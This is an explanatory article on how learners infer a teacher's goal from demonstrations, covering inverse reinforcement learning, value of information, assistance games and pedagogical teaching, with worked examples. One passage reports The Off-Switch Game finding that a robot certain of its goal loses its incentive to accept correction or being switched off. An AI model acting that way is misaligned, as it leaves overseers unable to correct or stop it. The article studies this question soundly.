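# How AI agents ask for and give demonstrations when a goal is ambiguous

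## How one agent infers another's goal, and where ambiguity comes from

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Usually, a teacher knows the goal, and a learner must infer it by watching the teacher and often then act on it. The teacher may be a person, such as someone guiding a robot arm through a household task. In many experiments, it is a program that stands in for a person, even where the paper calls it "the human". Inferring the goal is difficult because behaviour usually fits more than one.

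Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, with one box to the left and another to the right. The teacher wants the contents of one box, but the learner does not know which. The learner has a recording of the teacher walking up the corridor, but the recording stops at the fork. The goals "open the left box" and "open the right box" both explain every step in the recording, so the learner cannot tell which is correct by watching it again. Goal ambiguity means that two or more goals explain the same demonstrations.

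*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to the person, or it may matter but they had too much else to control. The robot receives the same demonstrations either way, so it may later carry coffee too close to the laptop.

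### States, rewards and the inverse problem

A state describes the situation at one moment (here, where the teacher stands), and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function expresses a goal formally by assigning numbers to states and actions. For example, "open the left box" becomes +10 for opening the left box and −10 for opening the right one. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions that the teacher performs and the learner observes.

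In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, the learner must determine which reward function the agent is optimizing. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) traces inverse optimal control, a closely related problem in control theory, to work by Kalman in 1964.

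In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the name "degeneracy" to the central problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Some of the degeneracy is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choice, but the rest matters as soon as the learner has to act. Ng and Russell used heuristics to pick the reward function under which the observed policy stands out most from other policies. This yields a single answer, but the rule for choosing it comes from the algorithm's designers, not the teacher.

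*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed keeping all the candidate goals instead of choosing one. It gives an example with four states in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's behaviour, and concludes that the learner needs a probability distribution over reward functions. This distribution is the learner's belief. It gives each candidate goal a probability, which the learner revises as evidence comes in. The distribution is important for deciding when to ask, because a learner that stores only its best guess has no record of how unsure it is, so it can't work out whether a question is worth asking.

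### A teacher who sometimes errs

To revise a belief, the learner needs to know how likely each action would be under each goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest one is that the teacher always acts optimally, but then a single slip rules out the true goal for good. Ramachandran and Amir used a softer version, the noisy-expert model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

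P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), where the sum is over all actions a′ available in state s.

Here Q\*(s, a) is the value of action a, meaning the total reward the teacher can expect after taking a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β times its value), where β represents how reliably the teacher picks good actions. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, whatever the goal. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and in the limit the teacher always chooses it. Because β multiplies the value, it can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.1 describes a careful teacher if the values of the actions differ by hundreds, but a nearly random one if they differ by less than one.

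At the fork, the step towards the correct box for the teacher's goal has value +10 and the step towards the wrong box has value −10. With β = 0.1, the two steps have weights exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the teacher steps towards the correct box with probability 0.88.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the noisy-expert formula. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve a given expected reward, the formula is the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further assumption. β falls as the teacher's tolerated error rises. This justifies the formula for a modeller who knows nothing else about the teacher, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Skalse and Abate list known departures, among them that people are often sensitive to risk and discount the future in a different pattern from the usual models. *Mitigating Cognitive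 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the formula as the standard model of human decision-making, usually with one fixed β for everything a person does.

### One update, with numbers

To update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a teacher with that goal would have acted as observed, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the learner starts at 0.5 for each box, with β = 0.1, and a longer recording includes one step to the left at the fork.

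- Left box: 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44
- Right box: 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06

The two products sum to 0.50, and dividing by that gives a belief of 0.88 in the left box and 0.12 in the right. A second, independent demonstration that also turns left would raise 0.88 to about 0.98. (Multiplying demonstrations together like this assumes that the teacher's policy stays the same throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats a case where it does not, because the observed agent is still finding out what it likes.)

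The shorter recording ends at the fork. Walking on up the corridor has value 10 under either goal, since the teacher can still reach the correct box. If turning back wastes time worth 2 points, its value is 8, also under either goal. The noisy-expert formula then gives "walk on" a probability of 0.55 whichever box the teacher wants.

- Left box: 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275
- Right box: 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275

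After rescaling, the belief is still 0.5 for each box, and a hundred such recordings would not change it. If the learner had started at 0.7 for the left box, it would still be at 0.7 after all hundred, because the update depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which here is one. The same thing happens in the coffee cup example. Merker and colleagues give each feature of a task its own β, and when the β for laptop distance is close to zero, every possible weight on that distance makes the demonstrations about equally probable.

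With two goals, the learner's belief is easy to calculate by hand. With thousands of states, the learner usually cannot compute it exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir approximated it by drawing samples. They tested the method on random decision problems of 10 to 1,000 states, using two programs as teachers. One had learned by trial and error and stopped short of optimal, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The sampled beliefs led to better estimates of the reward, and better policies, than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a learner that must act while still unsure, with no chance to learn more, should average the candidate reward functions, weighted by belief, and do whatever is best for that average.

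### What an answer is worth

That average gives the value of acting now. Suppose the learner must open one box itself, for the same +10 or −10, and it assigns probability 0.6 to the left box being correct. Opening the left box is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and opening the right box is worth −2, so acting now is worth 2. If the learner asked first, and the teacher's answer were certain to be correct, the learner would open the correct box and collect 10, so the answer is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

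At a belief of 0.99, the same calculation gives 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 for acting now. A perfect answer still leads to 10, so getting the answer is worth only 0.2.

Decision theorists worked out this quantity, the value of information, in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to an agent that can ask a user questions. The agent subtracts the value of its best action now from the expected value of its best action after the answer, and asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. For the two boxes, a perfect answer is worth 20 × (1 − p) points, where p is the probability the learner assigns to the likelier box. If the penalty is 1 point per question, the learner should ask while p is below 0.95 and open a box once it is above.

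The contrast is sharper when answers can be wrong. Suppose the teacher's answer is correct 80 percent of the time. At a belief of 0.6, the learner should follow the answer, which leads it to the correct box 80 percent of the time. Its average reward is then 6, which is 4 more than without the answer. At 0.99, an answer of "right" would lower the belief in the left box only to about 0.96, and the learner would still open the left box, so the answer is worth nothing. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove that if a learner updates by Bayes' rule and then takes its best action, an answer never lowers the expected reward, before any penalty for asking. It raises the expected reward only if some possible answer would change what the learner does.

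Whether an agent should gather more information before acting depends as much on the stakes as on its doubt. In the tiger problem, an old exercise in planning under uncertainty, an agent must open one of two doors, and the penalty for opening the one with the tiger behind it is much larger than the reward for opening the other. In the version in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), opening either door at even odds has an expected reward of −45. After some listening, the expected reward for opening the door more likely to be safe rises to −12, and after more listening it rises to 5.6. An agent at −12 still does well to keep listening, even though it already clearly favours one door.

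In the proof, the learner weighs the possible answers by its own belief, so if that belief is wrong, the computed value of asking is wrong too. The table covers a single step to the left at the fork, starting from even odds, with only the learner's assumed β varying.

| Assumed β | Belief in the left box | Value of acting now | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 2 | 8 |
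| 0.1 | 0.88 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.23 | 0.99 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose the teacher's true β is 0.02, so it steps the wrong way four times in ten. A learner that assumes β is 0.23 watches one step, becomes 99% confident in the goal it infers, estimates the value of asking at 0.2, and does not ask. It then opens the wrong box four times in ten. Its regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one, is 20 for each wrong box and 8 on average, which is what the answer would have been worth. A confident learner sees little reason to ask, even when it is wrong. This fits a finding in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference.

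The same logic applies to accepting correction as to asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzes a robot that a person can switch off, and traces the robot's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about the goal. The robot loses that incentive once it is certain of the goal, whether its certainty comes from good evidence or a bad assumption.

### Remedies and sources of error

One way to resolve an ambiguous demonstration is for the learner to make a query, which is any request for information. It can be a plain question ("which box?") or a request for a demonstration that starts from a more informative state. Bajgar and colleagues have the learner pick the starting state, which in the corridor would mean starting the teacher at the fork. Learners often choose among queries by information gain, the expected reduction in their uncertainty, measured in bits. Merker and colleagues'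 robot names the feature it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations with that feature in mind. They tested this in simulation and with people teaching a physical robot arm, and the targeted requests recovered the reward better than random ones.

A literal teacher only pursues the goal, while a pedagogical teacher also acts to make the goal easy to infer. In the corridor, a pedagogical teacher might drift towards the left wall long before the fork. Standard IRL assumes a literal teacher, one that acts as if no one were learning. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the backup supplies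 are.

The teacher and learner can also both adapt. Suppose the teacher can drift left without losing reward under either goal. A literal learner assumes that the teacher is simply pursuing its goal, so it considers the drift equally likely under both goals and learns nothing from it. A pragmatic learner allows for a teacher that is trying to be informative, so it treats the drift as a hint about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model both sides together as an assistance game, in which teacher and learner receive the same reward but only the teacher knows the reward function.

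The remedy depends on what has gone wrong. If the learner has too little data, as after one noisy step at the fork, more of the same kind is enough. If its data cannot separate the goals, as with the corridor recordings, it needs a different kind of evidence, perhaps from a different environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations from a single fixed environment only partly identify the reward. If the learner's assumptions about the teacher or the possible goals are wrong, which is called misspecification, more data can make it more confident in the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

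## Why a shared reward makes teaching worthwhile, in the paperclips-and-staples game

In the simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner adopts the teacher's reward function as its own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a robot that had watched someone get up, wash their face and get a coffee would then wash its own face and try to drink coffee. The person would rather have the coffee ready when they finish washing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the learner the fixed objective of maximizing the teacher's reward, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is.

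### The game and who sees what

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) formally defines the assistance game as a tuple M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The superscripts H and R stand for "human" and "robot", here the teacher and the learner.

- S is the set of states of the world.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the teacher and to the learner.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both actions.
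- Θ is the set of possible goals. Each goal is a parameter θ, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward under that goal.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and goal.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value.

The game starts with a state and a goal, θ, drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the teacher sees θ, which stays fixed. At each step both players see the current state, choose an action, see the other's action and receive the same reward. As Hadfield-Menell told Filan, only the human teacher sees that reward, and a learner that could see it could often calculate θ directly. Hadfield-Menell calls this set-up the simplest base case of an assistance game. Real cases involve several people, goals that change and a world that nobody sees in full.

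The tuple includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. The learner wants to know θ because its reward depends on θ, so information has the same kind of value as in the two-boxes example. The teacher cares what the learner believes because the learner's later actions produce part of the teacher's reward. Earlier research on optimal teaching made efficient learning the objective, but in an assistance game it is a by-product of maximizing the shared reward. The teacher should therefore stop teaching as soon as more teaching would lower the total reward.

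This depends on treating the teacher as a player. Fern and colleagues had already studied an assistant that helps someone with a hidden goal, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits both their work and the 2016 paper with introducing assistance games. But Fern and colleagues modelled the person as part of the environment. Their assistant predicts the person's behaviour, but the person never adjusts it and so cannot decide to teach.

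### Why the learner's belief is all it needs to remember

In principle, each side's policy can depend on everything it has seen since the game began. Finding the best pair of policies for agents that act on different information is NEXP-complete in general. General algorithms take doubly exponential time, because each agent may have to reason about what the other has seen and what the other thinks it has seen.

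Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this with a device from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the agents know in common. The right action depends on θ, which the coordinator doesn't know, so the coordinator gives the teacher a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The teacher then takes the action assigned to the actual θ.

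In an assistance game, θ is the only information the two players don't share. The coordinator therefore knows exactly as much as the learner and faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, every assistance game has such a POMDP, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the original game. The two players can also carry out the coordinator's decisions, because both have seen everything the coordinator has seen and can work out the same instructions.

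In a POMDP, the best decision depends on the past only through the current belief, because two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same prospects. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the learner uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the teacher uses both of these and θ itself.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the teacher can also track this belief, because both sides start from the same P₀ and see the same actions. They add that how an action changes the belief depends on the teacher's whole policy, since an action is evidence for one goal only if the teacher would have been less likely to take it under another.

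The reduction makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. The coordinator has to choose among whole rules, each of which assigns one of three teacher actions to every possible value of θ. With just eleven values of θ, there are 3^11 = 177,147 rules. Later methods avoid going through the rules one by one, and *AssistanceZero* works with about 10^400 possible goals, while most earlier studies had around ten or fewer.

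### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the incentive to teach with a small example of what they call an apprenticeship game, which has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. The teacher wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The learner knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, and initially considers all values equally likely. The teacher acts once in the learning phase while the learner watches, and then the learner acts once on its own in the deployment phase.

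The teacher can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The learner can make 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips. Making both kinds yields 100 items instead of 90, but only 50 of them are the kind the teacher prefers.

The learner receives no more evidence about θ in the deployment phase, so its best policy there is to maximize reward for the mean θ under its belief (Theorem 2). This extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about averaging candidate reward functions. Suppose the teacher makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the learner knows this. When the learner sees two staples, it believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, so it acts as though θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for fifty of each and 15 for ninety paperclips. If the mean is m, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m) on average and ninety paperclips are worth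 90m, while fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. The learner should therefore make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and fifty of each in between.

A literal teacher compares rewards of 2(1 − θ) for two staples, 1 for one of each, and 2θ for two paperclips. It makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A literal learner expects this, so when it sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with mean 0.25, and makes ninety staples. Likewise, it makes ninety paperclips when it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes fifty of each.

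Now suppose that θ is 0.49 and that the teacher knows how the learner will respond.

| Teacher makes | Worth now | Learner then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.02 | (0, 90) | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | (50, 50) | 50 | 51 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | (90, 0) | 44.1 | 45.08 |

A literal teacher looks only at the second column and makes two staples. By making one paperclip and one staple instead, the teacher gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. If the learner had known θ from the start, the pair could have earned 1.02 + 50 = 51.02, so they lose only 0.02 by having to communicate θ through what the teacher makes.

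The teacher's choice is really between three totals: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. They are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The teacher is indifferent between the staples and the mixture when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 1 − 51/92 = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

At the other end, 92θ = 51 gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The teacher should make one of each whenever θ lies between these two values, whereas a literal teacher would do so only at a single value of θ.

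A learner that knew θ would start making fifty of each at θ = 4/9, or about 0.444, which is slightly below the teacher's lower threshold. When θ is between these two values, the teacher would like the learner to make both kinds, but signaling this loses more than it gains. At θ = 0.445, the learner's better response is worth 0.05 more, but the signal that produces it loses 0.11. The teacher has less reason to teach when less is at stake in the deployment phase. If the learner could make only a tenth as many items, the teacher's lower threshold would rise to 5/11, or about 0.455.

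In the example, the literal learner sees one of each and becomes certain that θ is 0.5, when it is 0.49. It still does what the teacher wants, because the error does not change which action is best. A pragmatic learner, which knows that this teacher chooses its action to inform, would conclude only that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Its mean estimate is also 0.5, so it makes fifty of each too, and it responds to two staples or two paperclips as the literal learner does. Neither the teacher nor the pragmatic learner can do better by changing its policy alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this pair of policies is optimal for the game.

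One exchange of best replies happens to produce an optimal pair in this game. Lazarski and Fisac note that it doesn't always do so. They prove that it does in a class of games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, but this game has neither property.

### Expert behaviour need not be the best reply

Theorem 3 states the general point. Write π^E for the policy of a literal teacher, called the expert policy in the paper, and br(π) for a best reply to policy π. The learner's best reply to an expert, br(π^E), is to run IRL and then act on the mean of its belief. The theorem is that there are apprenticeship games in which

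br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

Standard IRL assumes that the teacher acts like an expert. It can be the best way to learn from such a teacher, but the teacher's best response to an IRL learner is sometimes to act differently.

The theorem proves that such games exist, but not that the gain in them is large. In the office-supplies game, the literal pair earns 69 on average over all values of θ, and the pair with the pedagogic teacher earns about 69.3. The pedagogic teacher departs from expert behaviour for only 11 percent of the possible goals. The improvement approaches 5 points when θ is close to 0.5 and falls to zero at the thresholds.

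Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of systems that learn from demonstrations to choose demonstrations that teach quickly, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward. They also warn designers that inaccurate assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software. They derived their prediction about users from the game, without observing real people.

### A rule for instructive demonstrations

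Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could solve the office-supplies game by checking every possibility. For longer tasks they used an approximation that works when rewards are linear in a set of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as closeness to some landmark, and the reward of a state is the sum of its features weighted by θ. The total reward of a path τ therefore depends only on its feature counts, φ(τ), which are the totals of each feature along the path. Two policies with the same expected counts have the same value, so a learner running IRL tries to match the counts in the demonstration.

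A teacher who knows this can work backwards. It first computes φ_θ, the counts that the learner would expect on average from someone with the true θ. Then it picks the path

τ = argmax [ φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ].

The term φ(τ)ᵀθ is the reward collected along the path. The other term penalizes counts that differ from those the learner associates with θ, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives this penalty. At η = 0, the rule produces the literal demonstration.

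Suppose a step spent at place A is worth 1 and a step at place B is worth 0.9. A learner that allows for some noise expects a person with these preferences to spend, on average, 5 steps at A and 4 at B. A literal teacher with nine steps spends them all at A and collects 9. Its counts are (9, 0), so the squared difference from (5, 4) is 16 + 16 = 32. A teacher that spends 5 steps at A, one on the way over, and 3 at B collects only 7.7, but the squared difference is 1. The second path scores higher once η, the weight on the squared difference, is above about 0.04. Because its counts are close to the average the learner expects, the learner can infer that B is good too.

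The penalty stands in for the learner's regret. The teacher ought to minimize that regret directly, but calculating it for every candidate path takes a lot of computation.

### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a grid. In the first half of each game, the teacher steers a robot from the middle of the map while the learner watches. The learner then starts from a random square and has to collect reward by itself. Each feature peaks at one point on the map and fades with distance, and both sides know where the peaks are. The learner does not know how much weight each feature has in the reward. The weights range from −1 to 1, and the negative ones make some places worth avoiding.

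The experiment used two programs as teachers. One gave literal demonstrations, and the other followed the rule above, with η tuned beforehand. The learner used maximum-entropy IRL, a 2008 method that applies the noisy-expert idea to whole paths, so that a path's probability grows exponentially with the reward it collects. The experiment had one condition with 3 features and another with 10. Each condition had 500 random settings of the reward, and both teachers taught every setting.

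The three measures of success were regret, KL divergence, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards, written as lists of numbers. KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, compares the paths predicted from the inferred reward with those predicted from the true reward. Lower is better on all three.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
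|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Literal | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Literal | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. In one example map with two good areas, the instructive teacher visits both, while the literal teacher goes straight to the better one and stays there, so its learner finds out little beyond where the maximum is.

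With ten features, regret fell by almost three quarters, although the distance between the rewards hardly improved. The learner was still wrong about much of the reward function but right about enough to act well, much like the learner that was sure θ was 0.5. In general, the measures agreed only loosely, so a study that reported only the distance between rewards would have made teaching with ten features look almost pointless.

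A follow-up varied how much noise the learner expects from the teacher. The parameter for this, λ, plays the same role as β in the noisy-expert formula. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. If λ is close to zero, the learner can't learn from any demonstration, just as with β. If λ is very large, the learner expects perfect behaviour, and many goals lead to the same perfect path. For example, a perfect teacher goes to A and stays there whether B is nearly as good as A or worthless. The learner has to expect some noise to treat time spent at B as evidence that B is worth something.

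These results show how much a teacher can gain when, like the simulated one, it knows which algorithm the learner runs and how much noise the learner expects. A person with a new household robot would usually know neither.

### What the pair must already have agreed

An optimal pair of policies is the best the teacher and learner can do if they coordinate perfectly before the teacher learns θ. The office-supplies game shows how much they can lose without that coordination. Suppose they agreed on the opposite code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". The teacher would waste its own two items but get the right ninety from the learner, and neither could gain by abandoning the code alone. This pair earns about 68.3 on average, only one point less than the optimal pair. But if the teacher uses the natural code and the learner reads it backwards,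 the average drops to about 24.8, well below the 51.5 they would earn if the learner ignored the teacher and always made fifty of each.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of computing a good pair of policies from that of getting two separate agents to play them. It studies repeated assistance games in which the goal can change from round to round. The paper proves that even when a single planner chooses both policies, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best pair's reward in the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt. It also gives algorithms that reach this fraction when the two sides learn separately.

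In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell put the word "solution" in air quotes, because an assistance game shows how well one strategy does against another, but the designer cannot choose the human teacher's strategy. The reduction in the 2016 paper assumes that someone can program both actors to follow a coordinated policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible in reality, though they suggest that the computed policies might help train people to be better teachers. They leave to future work how two independent actors could arrive at policies that are best replies to each other.

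## Demonstrations chosen to teach, by people in grid worlds and by robots stacking blocks

Psychologists also study how a teacher and a learner adapt to each other, usually with people in both roles. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher who picks examples according to what the learner will conclude from them, and a learner who knows the teacher does this. The teacher has a concept in mind, such as a rectangle on a board, and shows points labelled as inside or outside it. The same reasoning works when a teacher uses demonstrations to convey a goal.

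### Choosing examples by what the learner will conclude

For a concept h and an example d, the account consists of two formulas:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first formula, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe h, and the exponent α sets how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows it increasingly picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues keep α at 1. The second formula is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's probability of choosing an example as the likelihood.

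The formulas for the teacher's choices and the learner's beliefs each depend on the other's result. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what the learner would believe, then what the teacher would choose in response, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a "line game". In a version with three cells (left, middle and right), the concept is an unbroken run of one, two or three cells, so there are six possible concepts, all equally likely at first. The teacher picks two cells and labels each as in or out of the concept. For any concept, the teacher can choose from three true examples, one for each pair of cells. The table shows one round for two of the six concepts.

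| Concept | Example | Concepts that fit the example | Literal learner's belief in the true concept | Teacher's probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | Left in, middle out | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Left only | Left in, right out | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Left only | Middle out, right out | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Left and middle | Left in, middle in | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Left and middle | Left in, right out | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
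| Left and middle | Middle in, right out | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The last column is each belief divided by the sum of the three beliefs for that concept. For "left only" the sum is 2.5, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Suppose the learner sees "left in, right out". Both concepts fit, so a literal learner gives each a probability of 0.5. A learner who knows how this teacher chooses compares the probability that the teacher would pick this example for "left and middle" (0.33) with the probability for "left only" (0.20), and gives "left and middle" a probability of 0.625. That makes the example less useful for teaching "left only", so the teacher uses it less often for that concept, and further rounds push the learner's belief in "left and middle" towards 1. The learner comes to interpret the example as "left and middle" because a teacher with "left only" in mind had clearer examples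 available.

The equations can have more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one the rounds reach. So the teacher and learner still need something in common before they begin, as in the office-supplies game, but here it can be as simple as both starting from random choice. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people carry out the rounds in their heads.

The experiment tested the predictions on 73 students, using rectangles on a board. The 18 students who taught put most of their "inside" points in the corners (87 percent, after adjusting for area) and most of their "outside" points just beyond the edge (97 percent). Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, but students who picked their own points to ask about did not. None of the students had a live partner, and a program generated the points that learners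 attributed to a teacher. The experiment therefore shows that teachers and learners each act as though the other were reasoning about them, but it doesn't measure how well a real pair would do.

### What people change when they are showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to demonstrations in *Showing versus Doing*. Their model of "doing" is the noisy expert. A teacher who is "showing" considers how strongly a literal learner would believe in the true reward function after seeing each path, and picks a path with probability proportional to that belief raised to the power α. This is a single round of the recursion.

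In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goal squares. The instructions told everyone where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, and the other for how well a partner would do after watching their moves. If the goal is in the upper right corner and a rival goal is in the lower right, going up first is as short as going right first, but it is clearer because the first few steps to the right could also lead to the rival. On the two goals for which the model predicted a difference, people demonstrating for a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people demonstrating for a partner swerved more often on the way. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have swerved to signal that they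 were now heading straight for the goal.

In the second experiment, with another 60 people, those who were showing had to teach a rule that a learner could use on a different grid. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the exit. People who were showing went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and stepped back and forth across the border between two safe colours. On average, they returned to already visited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

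The two groups won about the same number of points. Lingering on a safe tile carried no penalty, so these people could teach while losing almost no points. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have given up reward to teach, as the teacher does in the office-supplies game when θ is 0.49.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which came closer to the true rewards when it learned from the people who were showing. A literal learner can therefore benefit from people who are trying to teach, not just from simulated teachers. Later work reanalysed the same data with learners that expect to be taught. In a later account of communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry special meaning only when both sides understand that the demonstrator intends to convey something. Without that understanding,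 an observer would see stepping back and forth between two tiles only as an inefficient way to reach the exit.

### Finding a small set of demonstrations that rules out rival goals

The recursion compares every demonstration under every goal, which is impractical when reward weights can take any value. Machine teaching is the search for the smallest set of training examples that leads a particular learner to a particular target. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) applied machine teaching to IRL.

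Their method works with inequalities. If an optimal teacher takes action a when b was available, then a must be worth at least as much as b. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this means

wᵀ(μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of weights and μ_a is the list of feature counts to expect after taking a and acting optimally from then on. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane and discards everything on one side. The teacher knows the true weights, so it can work out in advance which cuts a demonstration would make. It scatters random weights through the space, counts how many would survive each candidate demonstration, picks the one that leaves fewest, and repeats.

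In one of their tasks, crossing a dark square uses ten times as much battery as crossing a light one. Suppose the robot can either cross one dark square or go around it over n light squares. A teacher that goes around when n is 2 shows only that dark squares are at least twice as bad as light ones. If it goes around when n is 9, it shows that they are at least nine times as bad, and if it cuts across when n is 11, it shows that they are at most eleven times as bad. Two demonstrations where the choice is close therefore narrow the ratio to between 9 and 11, which a hundred demonstrations where the choice is easy would not do.

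In simulation, a learner given demonstrations from random starting squares needed about 16 times as many on two tasks, and 8 times as many on two others, to match a learner given the chosen demonstrations. All the demonstrations were optimal, so the difference came only from where they started.

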